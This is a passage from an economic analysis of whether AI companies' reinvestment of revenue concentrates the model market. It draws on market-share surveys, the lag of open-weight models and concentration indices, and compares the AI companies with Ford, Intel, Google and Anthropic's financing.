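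A leader can also keep its customers if leaving is expensive. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a business that builds an application on an established company's AI model and learns over time to adapt that model more cheaply. When a competing model appears, the established company finds it harder to keep the business as a customer if that experience carries over to the new model.

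### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers an extreme case of increasing dominance. If countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy pulls away. In the equation he uses, an economy that starts twice as large as another reaches infinite output in half the time, by which point the smaller one has only doubled.

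One objection Davidson weighs is trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries trade with each other, they form a bloc three times as large, which would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that a country leading in AI could reach that share, and the United States and its allies together are already above it.

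No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also reduce output. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can train on the leader's outputs, or buy a robot and take it apart. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. An American AI could earn a lot by telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

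He thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could do it. The company would first need to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI compute. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, buildings and machines, of which others own about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that could build copies of themselves and that stock doubled every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion.

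The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimated elsewhere that physical capital would double in about a year once AI could do all human work. At that pace, $1 trillion becomes $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else builds anything. He has since added that faster doubling is more plausible if the company first has a burst of software progress. The $1 trillion starting amount is also large, at more than four times what Anthropic has raised in total, including its November share sale.

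A company is better than a country at keeping secrets and refusing sales that would help its rivals. But its plan fails if a competitor matches its AI before the factories have multiplied, so it matters how long AI leads currently last.

### Changes of leader

The longest series on market shares comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. It covers businesses' spending on, or use of, AI models through an API, which lets a customer's own software call a model. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the early figures. The later ones come from the firm's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) and *2026* (2026).

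| Share of the business market | 2023 | 2024 | July 2025 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | – | – | 20% | 21% | 9% |

A company a quarter of OpenAI's size overtook it within two years, which would not have happened if the loop ran faster at larger companies. The two-company model can't produce this result at any exponent, because a ratio above 1 never falls below 1. Some factor other than size must have made the difference, and in the model that factor is part of k. Willison's quotation suggests it was quality, since some businesses switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the best model available.

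The past year fits increasing dominance better, because the leader extended its lead over both rivals. In the formula for two companies, each pair's implied exponent is the logarithm of the new ratio divided by the logarithm of the old one. It is about 1.5 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 2.8 for Anthropic and Google, and 4.9 for OpenAI and Google. All three are above 1, but one market can't have three such different exponents, so differences in the products probably explain much of the change here too.

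Google is the clearest evidence that having more money doesn't guarantee a larger share. Its parent company generated more cash from operations than any other large cloud company in the 2025 quarter compared earlier, yet Google's share still fell by more than half. One reason may be that Google doesn't put all its resources into its own models. Epoch AI notes that Google's compute is split between its AI research group, its other products, and its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

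Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and surveys by other firms rank the companies differently. A survey by the venture capital firm a16z found that OpenAI had about 56 percent of business spending on models, with Anthropic and Google gaining. The news site The Decoder points out that a16z invests in OpenAI and surveyed only 100 executives, all at very large companies. Menlo's survey put Anthropic first, and a16z's put OpenAI first. When the news site VentureBeat asked businesses in August 2026 which platform they mainly used to build AI agents, 33 percent named OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

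Payment records are better evidence than surveys. Ramp, a platform that American businesses use to manage their spending, counts how many of its customers pay each AI company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, reached 6.3 percent, up 2.2 points in a month. These figures don't measure how much businesses spend, and Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses.

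They still show a close race with a new entrant. In the same month, Ramp customers' usage-based spending on models grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic, so Anthropic, the leader, was growing more slowly than its main rival. The lead also depends on few customers. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get through Ramp, and most of these are technology, finance and technical service firms backed by venture capital. If a few of them switched supplier, the lead could change again.

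### The lag of open-weight models

Rivals can limit a leader's advantage without selling anything, by publishing open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The time these models take to match the best closed models is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with an index that keeps a common scale over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the open-weight model's release.

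| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate of the lag is longer than Raschka's for Kimi. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the whole history with one set of tests, because each test reflects the priorities of its time.

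The lag has no clear upward trend since 2024, although the leading companies' revenue and compute have grown enormously. This is hard to reconcile with a runaway loop, which should leave followers further behind over time. However, Raschka notes that companies may have better models they have not released, so the true lag is probably longer. A lag that stays the same in months also becomes a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, a rival three months behind trails by as much ability as one six months behind used to.

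### Price competition

Copying affects prices more than it affects market shares. Menlo Ventures found that open-weight models rose from 11 to 19 percent of the tokens (the pieces of words by which AI companies charge) that American businesses use, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, attributes this to lower prices. The average price of open-weight models fell in a year to about a third of its earlier level, reaching $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. At last year's price, the same usage would have made up about 12 percent of spending.

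This matters because the reinvestment loop depends on revenue. The makers of open-weight models earn little from them, so they can't fund much new compute this way, but the models also reduce what the leaders can earn. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. Some developers can also afford to give models away because they earn money elsewhere. Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and published the weights of a different model three days later.

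Cheap models threaten the leaders only if they can do the work customers pay the leaders for. Cloutier and colleagues think the best cheap models can now do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Kharazian reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 21 percent in one month. The share of spending that went to the most capable models rose slightly, to 69.5 percent, so customers did not simply move to weaker models.

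The evidence on prices is mixed. Falling prices suggest that no company can ignore its rivals, because one that could would not have to cut its prices. But customers still pay over five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, and the three leading developers' share of all business spending on AI rose from 50 to 69 percent in a year, according to Menlo Ventures. Many customers evidently think a model that is a few months ahead is worth the higher price.

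### Concentration in models, clouds and chips

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which American authorities use when they review mergers. It is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with ten equal companies has an HHI of 1,000, one with two equal companies has 5,000 and a monopoly has 10,000. The authorities call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

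In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) calculates the index for each step in making AI, from models to the minerals in chips. The table shows some of his results as of July 2026.

| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
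| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

He concludes that people who worry about concentration among AI developers are looking at the least concentrated part of the industry. He is right about chips but understates the concentration among models. His figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among hundreds of models, where Chinese open-weight models account for about 66 percent of activity. Menlo Ventures estimates that all open-weight models together account for 19 percent of usage among American businesses.

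The index is also very different when calculated from spending. Menlo Ventures' spending shares give an HHI of at least 2,770 for late 2025 and 4,070 for September 2026. By this measure, the model market became much more concentrated within a year, and its HHI is now more than twice the official threshold of 1,800. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a reason for caution, but the HHI would still be far above 1,800 if Menlo had overestimated Anthropic's share by a few points.

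A market leader can lose its position even when the HHI is high. In 2023, OpenAI's share alone contributed 2,500 to the index, and within two years it was in second place. The index measures market shares at a single moment, so a market where the lead keeps changing hands can have the same score as one where the same company always leads.

Concentration among suppliers affects who profits from the loop. Akimitsu uses a standard result that a 1 percent rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by 1 percent times the input's share of that cost. For gallium, a metal refined almost entirely in China, the share is tiny, so the danger is a supply cut, not a higher price. Compute made up about 57 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, so a 10 percent rise in its price would add almost 6 percent to those costs. A supplier with no real competitor can take much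 of the money that AI companies reinvest, which would slow their loops and speed up its own.

Ownership of the chips is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Most of them rent compute out, so small developers can compete without building data centres, but these five companies could decide who gets compute when it runs short.

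Cen, Gailmard and colleagues published a broader study, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, in November 2026. They searched the web for documents about 36 AI model developers, collected more than 13,000, and used a language model to extract every business relationship the documents describe, such as an investment or a supply contract. The result is a network of thousands of organisations. They calculate an HHI of 0.054 for compute and hardware and 0.036 for models on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 540 and 360 on the scale above.

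These numbers aren't comparable with the threshold of 1,800, because a company's "share" in the study is its share of documented relationships, not of revenue, chips or users. A contract worth $100 billion counts the same as a small pilot project, and a partnership that journalists write about in ten different months counts ten times. The data omit private deals and most documents in languages other than English. Cen and colleagues say that concentration would probably be higher if they counted revenue. Like Akimitsu, they find that hardware is more concentrated than models.

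They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their data are mixed. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, the share of relationships held by the top tenth of organisations rose. So did the inverse of the HHI, which is the number of equal-sized organisations that would produce the same index. A rise in that number means less concentration. Both measures can rise when many small organisations join the network, because the top tenth then contains more organisations.

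### What a runaway loop would look like

In a runaway loop, the largest developer would grow faster than its rivals for several years, through more than one generation of models, and no smaller company would overtake it. Comparing their growth requires revenue figures that count partner sales the same way for every company. Only the past year fits this pattern, and Anthropic's growth slowed late in that year.

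If reinvestment were concentrating the market, open-weight models would fall further behind. A lag that grew from three months to six, and then to twelve, on several different tests would be strong evidence that money buys a lead others can't copy. The leader could also hold its prices while its costs fell and its market share rose, because customers would have no good enough alternative.

Compute would give an earlier warning than market shares, since companies order it years before they use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses. If one developer's part of that total kept rising, and especially if it bought more than it could use, it might be trying to shut out its rivals, as Gilbert and Newbery predict. Epoch AI found that the leading developers use only a limited share of the world's AI compute, and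 shutting out rivals will be hard while that remains true.

The data centre delay that could reveal a company's returns exponent would also be the cleanest test of whether reinvestment concentrates the market. If a rival catches up with the leader during the delay, the companies return to their old positions when the exponent is below 1, but the rival's gain lasts and may grow when it is above 1. Anthropic's slow summer of 2026 could be a weak version of this test once several more quarters of revenue are known, though other things also changed that summer.

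## Comparing AI with earlier companies that grew on their own profits

The AI companies' reinvestment loops are only a few years old, so nobody has yet seen how one ends. Ford, Intel and Google also grew by reinvesting their profits, and did so for long enough to show what happens later. The comparison covers where each company's profit came from, how much of it the company reinvested, how fast it grew, what market share it reached, and what ended or preserved its lead.

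The reinvested share has no exact equivalent at a car maker. The closest measure in Ford's early accounts is the share of profit the company kept instead of paying to its owners. For Intel and Google, the closest measure is spending on research, buildings and equipment as a percentage of revenue.

### Ford's cheap cars

Henry Ford and his partners started the Ford Motor Company in 1903 with $49,000 in cash, plus patents, machinery and contracts that they valued at $51,000. Nearly all the later money came from selling cars. When the company raised its official capital to $2 million in 1908, the owners covered the increase by giving up $1.9 million in dividends. These figures come from the Michigan Supreme Court's 1919 opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, which also lists the profits and the number of cars sold, so the profit per car can be calculated.

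| Financial year | Cars sold | Profit | Profit per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 18,664 | $4.5m | $242 |
| 1912 | 68,544 | $13.1m | $190 |
| 1913 | 168,304 | $25.0m | $149 |
| 1914 | 248,307 | $30.3m | $122 |
| 1916 | 472,350 | $60.0m | $127 |

Ford earned about half as much on each car in 1916 as in 1910 but sold 25 times as many. It used its profits to buy machines that made cars cheaper to build, and it cut the price from over $900 to $440, which brought in buyers who could not have afforded a car before.

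The biggest saving came from the moving assembly line in 1913. According to *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2023), building a chassis took 12.5 hours of labour that summer and 2 hours 38 minutes in December. In 1914 Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 workers, while all other American car companies together needed 66,350 workers to make 286,770. By then Ford sold 96 percent of the cars priced under $600.

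Many Model T buyers were new to cars. Between 1908 and 1915, the number of cars per person grew by 840 percent in the least rural quarter of American states and by 2,050 percent in the most rural quarter. Eli and colleagues take this as a sign that the Model T enlarged the market, especially among farmers, as well as taking sales from other makers.

Even so, the loop seems to have been weakening while profits broke records. Between the financial years 1913 and 1916, Ford's accumulated profits at the start of the year rose fourfold, from $14.7 million to $59.1 million. Revenue rose only 2.3-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. This figure is rough, because part of the accumulated profit was in the bank and Ford kept cutting prices, but it is well below 1.

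### The Dodge brothers' suit

John and Horace Dodge supplied most of Ford's early parts and received a tenth of the company as part of the deal. By 1914 they were building their own cars, which put them in much the same position as the cloud companies that supply Anthropic, own stakes in it and compete with it.

Ford's shareholders received $41 million in special dividends between December 1911 and October 1915. In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the shares, said these payments would stop and the money would go into roughly doubling the existing plant and building a smelter on the River Rouge near Detroit, the start of what became one of the largest factories in the world. He also cut the price of the car from $440 to $360, although the company could not make enough cars to meet demand at the old price. A court later calculated that the cut gave up at least $48 million a year, compared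 with a profit of $60 million the year before. Such a cut is also a way of reinvesting, because the company gives up profit now to have more customers later.

The Dodge brothers sued Ford in November 1916. They asked for a dividend of at least 75 percent of the company's cash surplus and for an order to stop its expansion. The trial court stopped the expansion and ordered a dividend of about half the cash. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend but allowed the expansion, saying that judges are not business experts. It calculated that Ford had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and planned to spend $24 million, so the company could afford a large dividend. Henry Ford had testified that the company made too much money and should share it with the public. The court answered that directors must run a company mainly for the profit of its shareholders.

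The legal scholar Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, thinks this ruling made little sense as a whole because it let Ford build the factory while taking away the money for it. He calculates that if Ford had kept paying out 66 percent of its profit, as it did in 1915, its cash would have fallen to $0.3 million in 1917 instead of the actual $45 million. He admits this is the maximum effect. The court ordered one payment and set no permanent rate, and a judge asked for another dividend in 1917 would presumably have considered how little cash was left.

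Roe also points out that workers as well as owners had a claim on the profits. Ford raised its basic wage to $5 a day in 1914, at a cost of about $10 million a year. One reason was to keep a radical union out of the factory, since a strike would have stopped the assembly line.

The suit eventually lowered the company's payouts. Henry Ford resigned his post and threatened to leave, and the other shareholders feared that he would start a rival company. He then bought all their shares for $106 million, of which the Dodges received $25 million. After the buyout, nobody outside the Ford family could demand a dividend, though the company ran out of cash in 1920. *The Charismatic Corporation* (2018), a study of Ford's management, finds that the company paid out an average of 44.75 percent of its earnings before the buyout and 24.78 percent in the two decades after it.

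### General Motors overtakes Ford

General Motors paid out 77.86 percent of its earnings over the same two decades and still took the lead from Ford, so the company that keeps more of its profit does not always win. Ford's market share fell from about 42 percent in 1930 to below 20 percent in 1941, as Hounshell (1999) reports in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions* from the company's own figures.

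One reason it did not is that rivals could copy the assembly line. Eli and colleagues cite research by Daniel Raff, who found that Chevrolet, General Motors' cheap brand, roughly matched Ford's unit costs in 1926 or 1927. Ford's cost advantage had lasted about 13 years. By then many Americans already owned a car, but Ford kept selling the Model T until 1927. The company also disliked frequent model changes and selling on credit.

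Ford also got less for the money it kept. It bought or set up coal mines, timber operations, ships, an aircraft business and a railway, and many of its subsidiaries kept no profit accounts of their own. It never spent a lot of the money. Ford held more cash and similar assets than General Motors for most of the 1920s and 1930s, and it still had almost $300 million in cash in 1947. A low payout therefore doesn't prove that a company reinvested its profits, or that it invested them well.

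*The Charismatic Corporation* describes Ford as a company that deliberately put production ahead of financial returns and whose managers believed in doing so. It disputes the usual view that Ford was simply badly run. Its account of Ford's motives may be fairer, but General Motors still earned more.

General Motors kept its lead much longer than Ford had, but eventually lost it too. Its American market share fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt, according to Helper and Henderson (2014).

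### Intel's factories

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 with $2.5 million from investors. The company made memory chips at first. After IBM chose an Intel processor for its 1981 personal computer, processors became Intel's main source of profit.

Each new generation of chips fits more transistors on the same area of silicon, which makes a chip faster, cheaper or both. Intel was usually first to reach a new generation. It charged high prices until rivals caught up, and used the profit to build a factory for the next one.

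Under a rule of thumb named after Arthur Rock, the investor who raised Intel's first money, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises about 19 percent a year. A company that pays for its factories out of sales therefore has to increase its revenue by about 19 percent a year, unless it spends a rising share of that revenue on factories or builds fewer of them. Intel's revenue grew by 24 percent a year in the 1990s, from $3.9 billion to $33.7 billion, but by about 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2011.

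Intel still dominated processors in 2011, making about four-fifths of those in personal computers and over 90 percent of those in servers. Its annual report for that year shows $54.0 billion in revenue, of which 35 percent went into research, buildings and equipment. It also paid its shareholders $18.2 billion in dividends and share buybacks, almost as much as it reinvested.

Intel planned to introduce a new manufacturing process in about 2016, but engineering problems delayed volume production until 2019. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, had a comparable process in volume production in 2018. Intel earned more than $9 billion in every year of the delay, so a lack of money doesn't explain it.

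TSMC's customers probably explain more. TSMC made the chips for most smartphones, so it could spread the cost of a factory over more chips and had more production to learn from. Intel had turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, later said that Apple's price was below Intel's forecast cost and that the forecast turned out to be wrong. Intel's own sales had paid for the best factories in the world for decades, but TSMC could pay for its factories with the combined orders of Intel's rivals.

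In 2024 Intel spent 76 percent of its revenue on research, buildings and equipment, about the same as Anthropic's reinvested share in the first half of 2026. Intel lost $18.8 billion that year and suspended its dividend, and in 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The percentage Intel spent was high partly because its revenue had fallen by a third since 2021. A high reinvested share can mean that a company is growing very fast or paying to catch up.

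### Google's search profits

Larry Page and Sergey Brin raised about $26 million for Google in 1998 and 1999, and the company made its first profit in 2001. It auctions the advertising space beside search results and charges an advertiser when somebody clicks. Answering one more search costs very little, so most of the extra revenue is profit.

Google's revenue grew from $86 million in 2001 to $440 million in 2002, $1.5 billion in 2003 and $3.2 billion in 2004, or 5.1-fold, then 3.3-fold, then 2.2-fold. By the test of the one-company model, this loop was fading from the start. Google nevertheless went on to reach $350 billion of revenue in 2024 and to handle about 90 percent of American searches, so a fading loop can still leave a company very large and very hard to displace.

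The profits paid for AI research, data centres and, from 2015, Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which it now also supplies to Anthropic. Google bought the laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent 29 percent of its revenue on research, buildings and equipment and returned about $70 billion to shareholders, so unlike Henry Ford it did not have to choose between reinvesting and paying shareholders.

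Google's lead in search has lasted more than 20 years. Users' clicks help improve the results, and advertisers go where the users are. The company also paid phone and browser makers to make it the default search engine, which an American court ruled illegal in 2024.

Google's profits have helped it less in AI. Its researchers invented the transformer and published it, so OpenAI could use it to build ChatGPT. Google paid for much of the research behind the market for AI models, but it receives 9 percent of business spending on them, according to Menlo Ventures. Two younger companies now take most of the revenue.

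### What the cases have in common

| | Ford | Intel | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early outside money | $49,000 in cash | $2.5m | about $26m |
| Source of profit | Cheap cars from an assembly line | Processors | Search advertising |
| Share put back | 50% of profit in 1913–15, 85% in 1916–18 | 35% of revenue in 2011, 76% in 2024 | 29% of revenue in 2024 |
| Growth in revenue | 3.4-fold, 1913–19 | 8.6-fold, 1990–2000 | 37-fold, 2001–04 |
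| Market share reached | 96% of cars under $600 | Over 90% of server processors | About 90% of American searches |
| The lead | Lost to General Motors by the 1930s | Lost to TSMC in manufacturing by 2018 | Kept in search |

All three companies grew more slowly as they got bigger, even when they reinvested more. Ford kept 85 percent of its profit from 1916 to 1918, up from half in the three years before, yet its revenue grew 33 percent in 1917, 12 percent in 1918 and not at all in 1919. The First World War disrupted car production in those years, so the slowdown isn't a reliable measure of how well reinvestment drove growth.

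Ford and Intel both had plenty of money when they lost their leads. Customers began to want something different (a newer model of car, a phone chip), and a rival was better placed to supply it. This suggests that an AI company's cash reserves will be a poor guide to whether it is about to lose its lead. A new use of AI that its models serve badly would be a better warning sign.

### Where AI differs

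AI companies are growing much faster than these earlier companies did. Ford's best year in the court's list was 1913, when it sold 2.5 times as many cars as the year before. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold in six months of 2026, from a base of billions of dollars. Such fast growth would be less risky if AI companies paid as they went. Ford turned a finished car into cash within days, and in 1916 it had $18 million of liabilities against $132 million of assets. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about 13 years of revenue at its recent pace, so if its growth slowed as Ford's did, it would have chips on order that it could not use.

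Chips also lose their value much sooner than car factories. The owner of a factory that lasts 20 years has to spend about 5 percent of its cost each year to keep the same capacity, compared with 20 percent for chips that last five years. According to a 1947 Ford report cited by Hounshell, the company had worn out its plant faster than it replaced it in five of the previous ten years. Ford survived this, but an AI company that stopped buying chips for five years would have almost nothing left to run its models on. The short life of chips helps rivals, though, because a leader's older purchases soon stop protecting it.

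The AI companies have relied far more on outside capital. Anthropic has raised over $220 billion including its share sale, and OpenAI still needs investors to cover about half of its costs. Henry Ford could refuse his shareholders because his company didn't need their money. An AI company that spends more than it earns has to keep its investors satisfied because they cover the difference. So far they have kept investing and have had no reason to sue for dividends.

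The most important difference may be that AI can help with its own research. This isn't wholly new, since Intel's chips ran the software that engineers used to design the next ones, but people still did most of that design work. The older loops depended almost entirely on money, and Ford's elasticity of roughly 0.6 gives no reason to think that reinvestment alone would reach 1.

Whether AI is an exception therefore depends mainly on the research loop. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, whereas Ford's pace of improvement slowed after the assembly line. However, Anthropic's pace has doubled only once, and the company was also buying many more chips, which may explain part of the increase.

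### Reinvestors that failed

Ford, Intel and Google are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 car makers all reinvest 80 percent of their profits and three survive. Someone who studies only the survivors will correctly find that every successful company reinvested 80 percent, but will miss that the 97 failed companies did the same.

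The real car industry went through something like this. Hounshell writes that ten or fewer American car makers remained by the end of the 1930s, and that three of them made 95.6 percent of the cars in 1955. Many of the companies that disappeared must have reinvested their profits too, but few people study their accounts. The same goes for the telecom companies that laid too much cable before the crash of 2001.

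The three cases can therefore show how leads end, but they are weak evidence of how often reinvestment produces one. Comparing Ford with General Motors is more useful because they were in the same industry in the same years, and the comparison is evidence against the idea that the company that reinvests more wins. Adding AT&T or IBM would not fix the sample, since both were also winners and antitrust cases affected how long they led.

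### How long market leaders last

Economists have long disagreed about whether market leaders usually last. One view, associated with the business historian Alfred Chandler, is that they do, because a leading company's abilities change slowly. The opposing view, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that newcomers soon overtake them. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, noticed that nobody had defined how long a leader must stay in front to count as lasting. If a typical leader stays in front for 20 years, both sides can count that as evidence.

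He proposed a neutral benchmark in which market shares move at random, so a narrowing gap between the leader and its nearest rival is as likely to widen as to keep narrowing. In his data, if one company has four times the share of another, its share typically changes by twice as many percentage points in a year, which is half as much relative to its size.

A company can lead its market for decades by chance alone. Suppose a leader is no better than its rival but is 10 points ahead, and the gap typically changes by 3 points a year, at random in either direction. The standard formula for random movements gives the rival an even chance of catching up within about 24 years, and the leader more than a one-in-three chance of staying ahead for 50. Google's two decades at the top of the search market are therefore weaker evidence for a self-reinforcing loop than they seem, although a lead as wide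 as Google's is harder to explain by luck.

Sutton (2007) applied the benchmark to 45 Japanese industries over 23 years. In at least some of them, leading companies stayed on top longer than they would have by chance, as Chandler would have expected. But the method assumes that one company's gains are nearly independent of another's, and this assumption failed for four highly concentrated industries in the paper's 2004 version. The market for AI models, where a few companies take most of the revenue, probably resembles those four more than the rest.

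Used cautiously, the benchmark still helps in judging Anthropic's lead. In the Menlo Ventures figures, OpenAI led Anthropic by 38 points in 2023 and 10 points in 2024, then trailed by 13 points in late 2025 and 24 points in September 2026. The gap has moved by roughly 20 points a year. If those movements were random, OpenAI would have an even chance of retaking the lead within about three years. All three movements favored Anthropic, but three random movements would go in the same direction one time in four. Through luck alone, Anthropic could still be ahead in 2036 up to about 30 percent of the time.

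## Slowing a loop through finance: payouts, credit and investors

A company can lose its lead to better rivals or bad luck while it still has plenty of money, as Ford and Intel did. Its reinvestment loop can also slow because money runs short. Owners may ask for profits in cash, which leaves less revenue to reinvest. Lenders and investors may stop supplying new money, or regulators may make lending more expensive, and either reduces what the company can raise from outside.

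### Owners who want cash back

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, makes the best-known argument for requiring companies to pay out cash to shareholders. He defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that should earn more than its cost of capital, which is the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Managers like to keep this cash because a bigger company brings them more power and higher pay. They also don't have to justify projects to outsiders when the company funds them itself.

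Jensen thought owners should get the cash out before managers waste it. Debt is a stronger promise to pay out cash than a higher dividend, because managers can cut a dividend later, while a lender who doesn't receive the interest can take the company to bankruptcy court.

His main evidence was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, which brought the companies huge profits even as customers began to use less oil. The ten largest companies had cash flow of $48.5 billion in 1984, and the industry kept spending heavily on exploration, although by one set of estimates each dollar spent brought in less than a dollar. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about, such as retailers and makers of office equipment. The spending fell only when takeovers, or the threat of them, forced managers to borrow and hand the money to shareholders.

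Jensen cites research showing that, between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's shares tended to fall when it announced more exploration, while industrial companies' shares rose when they announced more investment. The same test would work for AI. If a cloud company's shares fell each time it raised its data centre budget, that would indicate that shareholders expected the extra compute to earn less than it cost.

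But a fading loop can still pay for itself in dollars, so shareholders could be happy to fund one and would ask for cash only when another dollar of compute no longer earned its cost.

Microsoft's 2004 payout is an example of how a very large payout affects research at a company with cash to spare. In July 2004 Microsoft had more than $60 billion in cash and short-term investments, and shareholders had complained for years that it was holding too much. That month it announced a special dividend of $3 a share, about $32 billion in total, and said it would buy back up to $30 billion of shares over four years. The special dividend equaled about two years of operating cash flow.

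Microsoft's annual reports show research and development spending of $7.8 billion in the financial year before the dividend and $6.2 billion in the year of the dividend. Much of this drop was an accounting effect, because unusually large charges for employees' stock options had inflated the earlier figure. Spending then rose every year and reached $8.2 billion in 2008. It fell from 16 to 14 percent of revenue over those three years, but a shortage of cash can't be the reason, because in 2007 Microsoft spent almost four times as much on buying back shares as on research.

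So the dividend used money that Microsoft was not going to spend on research anyway. A payout slows a loop only if the company would otherwise have reinvested the money, and a company short of compute is in that position far more often than Microsoft was.

### Founder control at Anthropic

Anthropic's outside shareholders could hardly force a payout even if they all wanted one. Directors decide on dividends, and outside shareholders cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

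The founders' special share and the trust's shares carry no right to dividends, so the people who control the board would gain nothing from a payout through those shares, though the founders also own ordinary shares. Mowshowitz titles one section of his review of the prospectus "There Will Be No Dividends".

The same votes rule out the hostile takeovers that disciplined the oil companies, because a bidder could buy every share on the market and still not control the board. A lawsuit like the Dodge brothers' would also be harder to win. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against a public purpose, so its directors could cite that purpose if shareholders demanded higher payouts.

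Anthropic's suppliers have a stronger hold on it than its owners do. Jensen valued debt because it binds managers to hand over future cash. Anthropic's compute commitments also bind it to hand over future cash, but in return for more compute, so they commit the company to the loop whatever its owners think of it. Kahn reports that Anthropic says it has to expand revenue rapidly to meet these commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. It has been offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would commit some of its customers' spending as well.

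Pressure to pay out cash can have more effect at the companies that rent out the chips. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* points out that companies old enough to distribute cash dominate the stock market by value, and most of the large cloud companies are of this kind. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, but Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share. If shareholders at those two decided that data centres were a poor use of cash, as oil wells once were, they could replace the directors with ones who would cut the spending, and Anthropic would have to find other suppliers.

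### Research that depends on investors

Jensen made an exception for fast-growing companies with many good projects and no spare cash. They have to keep raising money from investors, who can refuse. The research boom of the 1990s is the best place to look for evidence on whether a refusal reduces research.

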